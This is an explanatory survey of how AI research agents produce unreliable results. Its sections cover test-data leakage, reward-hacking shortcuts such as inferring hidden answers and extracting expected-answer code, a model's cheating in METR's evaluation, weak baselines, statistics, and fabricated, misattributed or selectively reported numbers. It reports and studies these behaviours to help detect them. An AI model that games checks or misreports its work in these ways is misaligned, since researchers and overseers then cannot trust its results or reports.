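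To test for leakage, the researchers randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. Even a model that had learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would be suspicious. Neither system peeked at the test data. But The AI Scientist v2 scored 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97% in another because it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or data it had made up. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two of its 20 runs. A check only for peeking at the test data would have missed these substitutions. Neither of Agent Laboratory's two papers disclosed the change, and The AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes omitted it too.

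The third failure tested was choosing whichever measure gave the better-looking result. The researchers supplied two equally reasonable measures and altered the test labels so that results looked better on one of them. They found no sign that either system favoured that measure. Agent Laboratory was instead sensitive to the order of the instructions, and used only the shape-based measure in all 20 runs where that measure came first. The AI Scientist v2 sometimes ignored both measures and used its own.

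The clearest failure was selection on test scores. Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 both use a scoring step to decide which experiment to develop or report. The researchers gave this step five candidate experiments, then swapped their test scores so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. If the step had not used test scores, the swap would not have changed its choices. Agent Laboratory chose that candidate in 78.5% of trials before the swap and 43.5% after it, while The AI Scientist v2 went from 82% to 31.5%. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the candidate with the worst training and validation results before the swap, but did so in 49% of trials afterward.

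To test whether a reviewer could have noticed each failure, the researchers had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, audit 200 projects, half of which contained the failure. The model was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it had only the paper, and 74% of the time when it had the logs and code. Its detection rate rose from 47% to 78%, and the share of sound projects it wrongly flagged fell from 44% to 30%. For leakage alone, accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80%.

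An auditor like this would still be hard to rely on. If 10 of 100 projects had a fault, it would flag about eight of those and 27 of the 90 sound ones, so more than three-quarters of its warnings would be false alarms. Some of the failures were also planted. The systems hadn't leaked test data themselves, so the researchers edited the code and logs to create examples, which may be easier to find than natural mistakes.

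The systems and the auditor are all from 2025, and current models are much stronger, so these rates are out of date. The selection problem may last longer because it comes partly from the software around the model. A better model can still select a lucky result if the software passes test scores to the scoring step.

### When agents find shortcuts

More capable agents can also find ways to score well that the designers didn't foresee. An Anthropic study from April 2026 provides a detailed example. It concerned weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. Researchers use this as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure was the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

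(method's score − weak teacher's score) / (best achievable score − weak teacher's score)

The "best achievable" score is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the best achievable score is 80%, and the method reaches 75%, then the method has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours over five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97 on a task about which chat replies people prefer. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning four existing methods.

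The researchers kept the correct test answers out of the agents' workspaces. The agents had to send their predictions to a separate service, which returned only a score, but they could do this as often as they liked. The researchers acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set. The 0.97 result is therefore the best of a long search, and it probably overstates how well the winning method would do on fresh data.

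The agents also found several shortcuts, mostly on mathematics and coding tasks. Some used patterns in the data that correlated by chance with the right answer. Some tried many random seeds and built on the one that happened to score best, or worked out a few hidden answers from changes in the returned score. On the coding task, where the model was supposed to judge whether a program was correct, agents ran the program instead, which bypassed the teaching method under study.

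The researchers had tried to make the tasks hard to exploit, yet they write that "None of the authors predicted these hacks". When they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours. Some shortcuts even worked on the harder test questions that the researchers had set aside, because those questions had the same accidental patterns. Separate test data is therefore not enough if it has the same flaw as the training data.

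Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, states that the team detected and disqualified the entries that used shortcuts. The team also tried the two leading methods from the chat task on the other tasks. The better one recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, where the human result was about half that. The second recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made coding performance worse. The better method's results are good evidence that the agents had found a real improvement, although the team retuned the methods' settings for the new tasks.

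At production scale, with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training systems, one of the agents' methods gained just 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The shorter account calls this the agents' "most effective method", but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task, so the trial is little evidence of whether the top-scoring method, at 0.97, would transfer. The researchers suspect that their simple set-up was to blame for the weak result, and also warn that agents' ideas tend to depend on the particular models and data used to develop them.

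### When a ruling on shortcuts decides the result

Researchers who find that a model took a shortcut still have to decide how to score the attempt. In June 2026, METR tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. It detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

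If the cheating attempts count as failures, which is METR's usual rule, the estimate is about 11 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If they count as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours, well beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Leaving them out gives an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

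METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. When a model cheats on a task, the attempt doesn't show whether it could have done the task properly. Counting the attempt as a failure makes sense for estimating how often the model will deliver honest work under similar conditions, but it could lead someone worried about the model's capabilities to underestimate them.

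## Weak baselines and random variation mistaken for progress

Suppose an agent reports that a model trained with a new method answers 74% of 500 test questions correctly, against 71% for the baseline. Suppose also that the code has no bugs and the test data stayed out of training and selection. The new method may still be no better than the baseline, because the agent may have run the baseline badly or the three-point difference may be luck. A checker needs to know something about the method to tell whether the agent ran the baseline well, and needs some arithmetic to tell whether luck could explain the difference.

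### How a baseline becomes unfair

A comparison is unfair if the baseline gets less tuning or computing power than the new method, is an outdated version, or has a score copied from a paper that measured it differently. This can happen without bad faith, because someone who has spent three months on a new method knows which settings suit it but may run the baseline with its default settings.

Optimizers are a well-documented case. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for training language models, and researchers have repeatedly claimed that rivals train them 1.4 to 2 times faster. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW and ten rivals separately on models of several sizes. Many earlier papers had taken their AdamW settings from the 2020 recipe for GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe, which controls how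 much each update changes the model's parameters, made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model. No rival was more than 1.4 times faster than a well-tuned AdamW, and the lead shrank to about 1.1 times on the largest model, which had 1.2 billion parameters.

Giving every method the same settings doesn't make the comparison fair either. Weight decay, which shrinks a model's numbers slightly at each step, worked best at about 0.6 for one optimizer and 0.1 for AdamW. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine groups of settings that a strong AdamW baseline should have tuned, and recommends comparable tuning budgets for all methods. Even careful researchers can get different results, and another 2025 comparison ranked the optimizers differently, apparently because it used smaller batches. A checker who can't tell whether a baseline is the best possible can still ask how many settings the agent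 tried for each method.

Besides the two software bugs, Limozin and colleagues found a baseline that was weak only because of its settings. The baseline, which was compared with a method called SRFT, was trained with one-tenth the learning rate and twice the batch size used in other papers. Switching to the other papers' settings raised the baseline from 48.3 to 53.8 and cut SRFT's lead from 7.6 points to 2.1.

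This is an old problem. In 2021, Schmidt and colleagues found that unequal tuning could explain most of the speedups claimed for the optimizers of the time. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) cite cases from 2011 to 2024 in three other areas of machine learning where simple, well-tuned baselines outperformed methods published over months of apparent progress.

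Agents make the same mistake, sometimes knowingly. In one of the 800 runs that Fei and colleagues examined, an agent forecasting the energy demand of heating and cooling systems noticed that its baseline was broken. It didn't make the one-line fix, and still opened its abstract with the claim that depended on that baseline.

### The 2025 reanalyses of reinforcement learning

In early 2025, many papers reported that new forms of reinforcement learning had made language models much better at mathematics. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven of the most widely shared. In most of them, the model's score before this training was well below the score that its developers or other researchers had measured. The likely causes were the wrong prompt format, a grading program that missed correct answers, unsuitable settings for how randomly the model picks its words, or a length limit that cut answers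 off. Reinforcement learning can raise the score by teaching a model to cope with these problems, for example by putting its answer where the grading program looks for it, even if the model gets no better at mathematics.

One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that a model gained 21.4 points on a set of 500 problems after training with random rewards. Its starting score was about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model before this training. If the trained model scores about 70%, most of the gain disappears. But a better evaluation might also have raised the trained model's score and left the gain intact. Chandak and colleagues compared numbers from different evaluations, so they couldn't tell which was true. Their evidence makes the reported gains uncertain but doesn't show that they are zero.

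Hochlehnert and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they ran the published models themselves, all with the same software. A popular test, AIME'24, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. The researchers ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to generate answers, and the standard deviation of the scores on small tests ranged from 5 to 15 points. Changing the hardware moved scores by up to 8 points.

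The table shows some of their results on AIME'24 and the following year's problems, AIME'25. Each figure is the mean of ten runs, followed by the standard deviation of single runs.

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (starting model) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B (starting model) | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 |
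| LIMR | 30.7 ± 3.2 | 7.8 ± 3.3 |

A mean of ten runs is more precise than a single run, so the ± figures do not rule out real gains on the first starting model. DeepScaleR's gain of 8.3 points on AIME'24 is more than three times its standard error of √((4.8² + 6.6²)/10), or 2.6 points. Open-RS3's gain of 1.0 point is about half its standard error, although the developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests.

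Repeated runs still use the same test problems, however. LIMR gained 10 points on AIME'24 and nothing on AIME'25, which suggests its developers fitted it to the older test, perhaps without meaning to. But it gained 12 points on a larger set of 500 problems, so the training had some effect. Of the methods that started from R1-Distill 1.5B, only DeepScaleR improved reliably across tests.

The two reanalyses are not independent, since Ameya Prabhu worked on both and one uses the other's measurements. But a year later, Limozin and colleagues, a separate team, found weak baselines in a different group of reasoning papers.

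### Is a gap of three points real?

In the example at the start of this section, the new method got 370 of 500 questions right and the baseline 355. If the two methods had answered separate samples of questions, the standard error of the gap would be:

√(0.71 × 0.29/500 + 0.74 × 0.26/500) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 points

Dividing the gap by its standard error gives a number called z, here about 1.1. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because a gap that large would occur only 5% of the time if the methods were equally good.

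In fact both methods answered the same questions. Suppose the new method got 40 questions right that the baseline got wrong, and got 25 wrong that the baseline got right. The other 435 questions don't favour either method. McNemar's test, the standard paired test for right-or-wrong answers, therefore uses only the 65 on which they differ:

z = (40 − 25)/√(40 + 25) ≈ 1.9

Pairing lowers the standard error because many questions are easy for both methods or hard for both. If the two sets of answers were unrelated, the methods would differ on about 200 questions, and the paired calculation would also give a standard error of 2.8 points. Because they differ on only 65, it gives 1.6. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that researchers can often detect differences several times smaller if they also average each model's answers over repeated attempts. A checker needs the individual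 answers from the run record to do any of this, not just the two percentages in a report.

Neither calculation shows whether the new method is better. A z of 1.9 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06. If the methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 6% of the time, but that does not mean the new method has a 6% chance of being useless. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 6.2 points, so the data are consistent with no improvement or a large one. Even a significant result would not account for variation between seeds, and no test on the answers can show that the baseline was badly tuned.

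The experiment was also too small. A test's power is the chance that it detects a real difference of a given size. If the true gap is three points and the methods differ on 13% of questions, a test with 500 questions will find a significant gap less than half the time. The number needed for 80% power is roughly:

0.13 × ((1.96 + 0.84)/0.03)² ≈ 1,130 questions

Without pairing, it would take about 3,500 questions for each method. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends this kind of calculation when designing benchmarks, and warns that a benchmark too small to detect a gap doesn't show that two models are equal. On very small tests, reaching statistical significance may be impossible. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark about when agents have permission to act, compares results on 45 scenarios at a time. If two models differ on five of them and all five favour the same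 model, the exact p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625, which is above the 5% threshold.

Research agents add another source of variation because they can turn the same idea into different programs. *The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve programs written from one description, whose scores on 160 shared test items ranged from 86.25% to 87.5%, a difference of two items (p = 0.50). Across 18 tasks, the programs that agents had selected for their good results beat the baseline by an average of 0.48 points in one set-up and 0.80 in another. New programs written from the same ideas gained only 0.10 and 0.35. A few tasks accounted for most of the difference, so the problem may be rare but large when it occurs.

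### Why cheap experiments produce more false successes

Suppose an agent tests 20 useless variants of a method, and each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

This is closely related to reporting the best of many runs. Real tests are seldom fully independent, because an agent often compares every variant with the same baseline run. If that run scored low by chance, several useless variants can all appear to beat it.

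Faster experiments also change which ideas get tested. When each experiment took weeks, researchers had a reason to try only their most promising ideas. Suppose that one idea in ten works, and that the tests detect half of the real improvements but also pass 5% of the useless ideas. Out of 100 ideas, an average of five real improvements and 4.5 useless ideas will pass. If an agent instead tries 1,000 ideas of which only one in fifty works, an average of ten real improvements and 49 useless ideas will pass, so most of the apparent successes will be false even though the tests are as strict as before.

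The agent also has many choices within each experiment. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that a study of language models could reasonably use a dozen prompt wordings, three model families and several settings for randomness. Four such settings would make 144 possible versions of the study. According to Ding and colleagues, research agents often report results from a single seed with no estimate of the variation, and a typical system keeps no record of the comparisons it discarded.

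*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) simulated trials of a job-support programme with 2,000 participants and no effect on any outcome, then asked agents for a "compelling, defensible finding". Four agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, compared with 5% for a single test chosen in advance. Each trial measured nine outcomes at two dates. Testing all 18 would produce at least one false positive about 60% of the time if they were independent, and the agents could also choose which participants to include.

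The request for something compelling probably contributed. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) gave two agents a fixed hypothesis and told them to look for the defensible analysis that best supported it. The share of estimates significantly below zero rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, but both changes were within the uncertainty. Agents may do less harm when someone else has chosen the question.

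The most direct remedy is to specify the analysis in advance, as researchers do in drug trials. The researcher writes down the measure, baseline, number of runs and statistical test before the agent sees any results. This limits the agent's freedom to explore, which is often why researchers use an agent.

Another remedy is to correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by that number, so with 20 tests a variant needs a p-value below 0.0025. This brings the chance of any false success back to about 5%, but the experiment in the example would then need around 2,150 questions instead of 1,130. The correction also works only if every test is counted. Some of the agents that Gunsilius and colleagues tested corrected their own results, but the corrections failed because the agents had chosen which tests to count after looking at the data.

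An agent can also explore freely and then test its one chosen result on fresh data. The later mathematics problems served as the fresh data for LIMR. If no fresh data exists, Gunsilius and colleagues suggest rerunning the agent on random portions of the original data. The researcher divides the rate at which the agent picks the same analysis when its result looks favourable by the rate at which it picks that analysis overall, then multiplies the p-value by this ratio. A p-value of 0.03 with a ratio of 2.4 becomes about 0.07. In simulations, this brought the rate of false successes close to 5%. But the method takes many agent runs, and it can't correct for coding errors or for a person who rewrites the instructions after seeing the results.

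### Measuring the variation first

A 2026 speed benchmark gives an example of careful measurement. Agents tried to shorten the time needed to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy on one graphics processor, starting from a record of 1.98 seconds. The software timed each attempt 4 to 16 times during the search, but the researchers ran each solution 200 times for the final comparison. The best solution, by Claude Fable 5, took 1.828 seconds, a gain of 7.6%. If the runs are independent, the standard error with 200 runs is about one-seventh of that with four.

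Some machines were faster than others, so repetition alone would not have been enough. In one run, the agent spent about 60 rounds resubmitting its work to try to get a fast machine. In another, it submitted slightly different copies of the same program so that each counted as new and got its own timing. The researchers therefore averaged over many machines of the same type. They also removed changes that only moved work outside the timed period. Before that, the gain had appeared to be 22%.

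Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a similar contest in which agents tried to train a small language model to a target loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times with fixed seeds and reach a mean loss below 3.27859. The organisers fixed the number of runs because earlier agents had exploited the freedom to choose it. A method that only just reached the target on average would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing, but an agent that made 100 independent claims for such a method would have almost a 10% chance of at least one false record.

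Many of the agents handled variation well. In 62 of about 100 runs, they measured the noise themselves instead of relying on the organisers' estimate, which was slightly too high. In 42, they found that results varied much less when they reused the same seed, so they could compare two methods more precisely without extra runs. This is pairing again, with seeds in place of questions. Weaker models tended to abandon an idea after one bad seed, so they also mistook noise for failure. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a system built to measure seed variance first and credit only improvements that clearly exceed it.

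### When a large effect needs no statistics

Many researchers would say these checks are unnecessary when the effect is large, and they are right if the gap is many times larger than the known variation, the test has plenty of cases, and the result isn't the best of a huge search. If a method raises accuracy from 10% to 90% on 500 questions, for example, nobody needs a p-value to rule out luck. Gains that sound large often don't meet these conditions on small tests, since a 10-point gain on AIME'24 is a difference of three questions.

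Limozin and colleagues relied on this argument themselves. Because training was expensive, they reproduced two rival methods only once each, and noted that the gaps were much larger than the variation they had measured for their own method. Their method averaged 57.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, while their reproduction of one rival, LUFFY, scored 46.3. A gap of 10.7 points is very unlikely to be due to luck. LUFFY's developers had reported 50.1, so part of the gap may come from how Limozin and colleagues reproduced it, but their conclusion still holds because 57.0 is also higher than 50.1.

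A large gap can also be a reason to look harder at the baseline. The biggest lead in the same paper is 22.2 points, on Llama-3.1-8B. The rival methods' scores come from their own papers, which used the simpler instructions for that model. Running more seeds would not show how much of the lead comes from this difference, but running the rival methods with the full instructions too would.

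## Reports that claim more than the experiment showed

Suppose the X-ray experiment has no bugs or leakage, the baseline is well tuned, and the new method gets 912 of the 1,000 test images right. The agent can still write a misleading report by overclaiming, which means stating a conclusion stronger than the experiment supports. Overclaiming takes at least five forms.

| Form | Example | What a checker needs |
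|---|---|---|
| Invented number | The agent reports an average over five seeds but trained only one model | Run record, unless the number is impossible |
| Misattributed number | The agent gives the validation accuracy as the test accuracy | Run record |
| Selective reporting | The agent trains 20 models and mentions only the best | Run record |
| Missing limitation | The agent doesn't mention that every patient was an adult | Usually the run record or the data |
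| Conclusion that doesn't follow | The agent gives the correct accuracy, then concludes that the model outperforms doctors, though the study tested no doctors | Report alone |

Simple arithmetic on the report sometimes exposes a false number. A single model's accuracy on 1,000 images must be a multiple of 0.1%, so it can't be 91.25%. A z of 1.9 gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.06, not 0.04. But a plausible false number will pass these checks, and most reviewers will miss it too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study in which ten of 37 manuscripts by autonomous systems passed an automated review. Human reviewers found fabricated or unsupported claims in the accepted work.

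### Integrity failures in 135 papers

For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 15 unpublished research ideas from ten scientists in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. Nine agents each wrote a paper on every idea. Their instructions stated the rules, including that every number must trace to a log entry. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, then compared each paper with its code and logs four times, and the researchers combined the verdicts.

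None of the 135 papers met all the requirements, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 papers the description didn't match the code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have completed work that it hadn't done. Many papers had more than one of these faults. Only two presented a number typed into the program as if the program had computed it.

A paper failed the check if it broke a single rule. One agent wrote that it had trained a model for 400 epochs, or passes through the data, when the logs showed 320. Another claimed ten seeds but had run nine. These statements are false, but less serious than inventing an experiment. If papers had needed to follow only 90% of the rules, 31 would have passed instead of 21.

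A false claim that work is complete can arise without apparent intent to deceive. For example, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments included them at only one. It then wrote a completion check that took its list of experiments from the launch program instead of the plan. The check reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started.

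GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents never passed. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it ranked itself first. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers again. It passed 12, compared with GPT-6 Astra's six, but it too found the fewest faults in the papers by OpenAI's agents. The ranking of the companies is therefore more believable than the exact failure rate.

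### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also used the benchmark's files to find out where unsupported numbers come from. They sampled 256 numbers from 18 papers and compared each with the agent's result files. After they set aside 45 that weren't results, such as chosen settings, 211 remained:

- 158 matched the result that the paper described.
- 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run.
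- 6 were not in the files at all.

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were real numbers in the wrong place. The figure falls to 81% after adjusting for how the researchers chose the sample. The six missing numbers may not be inventions either, because an agent can compute a value without saving it. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that looked well supported, so 53 out of 211 is not an error rate for whole papers.

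One agent reported an error of 0.045 for its new method, but the number was a standard deviation from a different run. Another gave its own method a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the baseline. A third reported that its method multiplied the resources needed for a quantum computation by 1.57, but the only 1.57 in its files was the number of seconds a step took.

Searching the agent's files for each reported number failed to catch 87% to 95% of the unsupported ones. The files can contain thousands of values, so almost any number will match something. One reported result, 0.1000, matched 24 entries, none of which recorded that result. When the researchers changed the last digits of reported numbers, 88% of the false values still matched an entry.

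The researchers therefore built a checker that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around each match in the files. It then repeats the search with up to ten false values close to the original. For 0.4583, these range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker computes a p-value:

p = (1 + number of false values that fit at least as well) / (1 + number of false values tried)

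If none of the ten false values fits as well as the original, p is 1/11, or about 0.09. The checker accepts a number only if p is at most 0.1 and the words match closely enough.

Of the 85 numbers it accepted, 78 were correct. But it accepted only about a quarter of all numbers, and most of the rest were correct too. A failure to match is therefore a reason to check a number further, not evidence of an error. A language model given the same evidence accepted 95% of the correct numbers, but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones.

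Checking only a paper's headline numbers may make the paper seem more reliable than it is. The AI judge rated Claude Opus 5.5 almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol for integrity, but the checker could confirm only 14% of Opus 5.5's numbers, against 63% of Sol's. The judge applied only two or three traceability tests to each paper. The researchers suspect that it looked mainly at headline results, which Opus 5.5 reported correctly, but they haven't confirmed this.

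The study covers only one benchmark, and its two annotators were members of the research team. They agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers that both labelled, though only after the first annotator had corrected four labels that broke the written rules. When that annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers, every change was towards misattribution, so the study may slightly undercount it.

### How often agents overclaim

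Fei and colleagues examined 800 runs that cover a wider range of faults. Eight systems each attempted 100 tasks based on published science, and an AI judge searched the full run records for 45 kinds of failure. Experts had developed the list of failures by reading runs and recording what went wrong.

In 78.1% of the runs, the agent overclaimed and concealed negative results. In 77.5% it drew a conclusion its method didn't support, in 62.2% it left out a critical limitation, and in 60.5% it made a claim it could not trace to anything it had run. These rates are approximate. On 50 runs that experts also labelled, the judge found 81% of the failures the experts found, and about 15% of its findings were false alarms.

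Invented results were less common and varied more between models. They occurred in three of the 100 runs by Claude Opus 4.8, three by Claude Sonnet 5 and 36 by Qwen3.7-Max. Unsupported claims in general were about equally common in all eight systems. A more capable model may therefore invent fewer results and still draw conclusions that its experiments don't support.

An older test of open-ended machine learning research, MLR-Bench (2025), found fabricated or invalid results in roughly 80% of the tasks given to coding agents, according to Lee and colleagues. Their own study found a similar failure rate, 114 out of 135, or 84%. That doesn't necessarily mean nothing has improved, because a paper could fail their check over one wrong detail, and the best agent failed on only four of 15 papers. Together with the low rate of invented results from the better models in Fei and colleagues' study,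 this suggests that outright fabrication has become less common in the strongest systems. The three studies used different tasks and standards, so they can't show by how much.

### Misleading reports without false numbers

An agent can also mislead readers with numbers that are all real. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two agents had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that neither had seen. Each could use 3,000 hours of graphics processor time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Sol's figure would have been 35% without an adjustment for how much its method slowed training.

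Both agents reran almost identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, while Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both agents also described in detail their new mechanisms, which had little effect, but barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on.

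Owen and Bye conclude that the reports "weren't directly untrue". To expose the problem, a checker would have needed to count the runs and measure how much each part of the method contributed. Tracing each number to its source would not have exposed it, because the best score did come from one of the runs. The judge in *Into the Unknown* found a problem in only 5% of its tests for selective reporting. Selection may have been rarer on those tasks, or it may be harder for a judge to spot than a number that contradicts a log.

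A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score on Epoch AI's task by partly rebuilding the human method, which had probably been in its training data. Its report was no more open about how the work was done, and omitted that it was based on an existing method.

### Why agents overclaim

One possible cause is that developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and raters may prefer a confident claim of success to an honest report of failure. The concealed negative results in Fei and colleagues' runs fit this explanation. But the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested dropped marketable claims in favour of negative results, although seven of 11 people asked beforehand had expected them to cherry-pick or to try analyses until one looked significant. None of these studies compared models trained with and without human ratings, so the evidence for this cause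 is indirect.

Agents may also be imitating published papers. Papers often state that every method used the same settings, and an agent may write this because papers usually include it. In one *Into the Unknown* submission, the agent described an "identical schedule" across its experiments when the records showed different ones. Fei and colleagues similarly observe that agents write up the work they meant to do instead of the work they did. These errors suggest imitation, but they could equally come from an agent losing track of its changes. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would give an agent one set of run records, ask it for both a research paper and a plain laboratory log, and compare the errors.

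A third possibility is that agents forget what they did during long runs, because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. In *Into the Unknown*, papers that passed the integrity check came from runs with a median length of 2.3 hours, against 9.2 hours for those that failed, but the slowest agents were also among the weakest. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues accounted for the agent and the task, the estimated effect of run length shrank by almost nine-tenths and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Lee and colleagues also found no clear link between the number of steps an agent took and its integrity score when they compared runs by the same agent. These results count against the idea that longer runs cause more false claims, but they don't rule out forgetting, since hours and steps are crude measures of how much an agent has to remember.

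The best-documented problem is that agents don't act on evidence they already have. In 82.5% of the runs Fei and colleagues examined, the agent identified a critical flaw while reviewing its own work, then reported the same conclusion anyway. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found that the agent checked its own work too leniently in 58 of them. These findings explain how overclaims reach the final report, but not why agents make them or leave them in.

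Fei and colleagues attribute the problem to the models themselves because it appeared in all eight systems. But their experiment can't separate the effect of the models from that of the surrounding software, since six of the eight systems used the same software and each model ran in only one system. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest having a program insert numbers into the paper directly from the result files. That should prevent many misattributions, but it would not have helped in Epoch AI's test, where the agents left out information they had.

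### Human authors overclaim too

People wrote the papers described in the previous section, which had weak baselines and exaggerated gains. Human authors also make many errors when reporting numbers. A program called statcheck recomputes p-values from a paper's other statistics. In a 2016 study that Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite, researchers used it to check about 250,000 p-values from psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. Most such errors seem to be accidental.

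That rate can't be compared with the agents' failure rates, because Statcheck tests whether the numbers in a paper agree with one another, while the studies of agents test whether the paper agrees with the run record. Human authors rarely publish a complete run record, so nobody knows how many of their papers would fail the *Into the Unknown* check. A human researcher could easily write "ten seeds" after losing a run. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) does compare agents' papers with human ones, but it warns that its automated reviewer "cannot be trusted in isolation". A quality score also would not measure overclaiming.

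The evidence shows that agents' reports are often unreliable, but not that they are less reliable than people's, because no study appears to have measured overclaiming by both on the same scale. To find out, researchers would need to give agents and people the same research problems, keep every file they produce, and have judges apply the same rules to each paper without knowing who wrote it.

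## Sanity checks, negative controls and known-answer tests

Comparing a report with its run record can expose a false claim, but the numbers in the record may be wrong too. To find out, a checker can run a test with a predictable outcome.

A sanity check is a quick test of something that must hold if the experiment works as described. If an agent reports training on 8,000 X-rays, for example, its program should load 8,000. A negative control is a run in which the effect should be absent, so any effect found reveals a fault. For instance, no model should find pneumonia in images of random noise. A known-answer test is a run on a case whose correct result the checker already knows, such as an older method with a well-established score.

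| Test | Errors it often catches | Errors it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sanity check | Silent bugs in loading data, computing the loss or updating the model | Leakage, selection of lucky runs |
| Negative control | Leakage, faulty scoring, results that don't depend on what the model learned | Bugs that hide a real effect |
| Known-answer test | Bugs that lower scores, badly run baselines, experiments too small to find an effect | Faults that affect only the new method or new data |

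None of these tests will catch a conclusion that goes beyond the experiment, such as a claim to outperform doctors when the study tested no doctors.

Negative controls come from older sciences, especially epidemiology, which adapted them from the laboratory. In a well-known case, older people who had a flu vaccine seemed much less likely to die in winter. Researchers then found that vaccinated people were also less likely to die before the flu season began, when the vaccine could not have helped. Healthier people were apparently more likely to get vaccinated, which explained at least part of the supposed benefit.

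### Five checks for a training run

The cheapest check takes one line of a log. Most programs that train a classifier use a loss of −ln p for each example, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. An untrained model choosing among K classes should give each of them a probability of about 1/K, so the average loss should start near:

−ln(1/K) = ln K

The expected starting loss for K classes is ln K, which is 2.30 for ten classes and 0.69 for the two in the X-ray experiment. With ten classes, a starting loss of 73.7 would suggest that the program sums the loss over a batch of 32 images instead of averaging it. If the classes are balanced, ln K is also the lowest loss a model can reach while ignoring its input, so a model whose loss stays there has learned nothing from the images.

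The checker can also train the model repeatedly on eight images. A large network should memorise them and bring the loss close to zero. If it can't, the gradients may not be reaching the model. This check could have exposed the DeepSpeed bug, which discarded the gradients from all but the first small batch. If the checker had split the eight images into eight batches of one, the model would have learned the first image and little about the others.

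A network can memorise wrong labels. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks' predictions matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training examples. The same networks did no better than guessing on test data.

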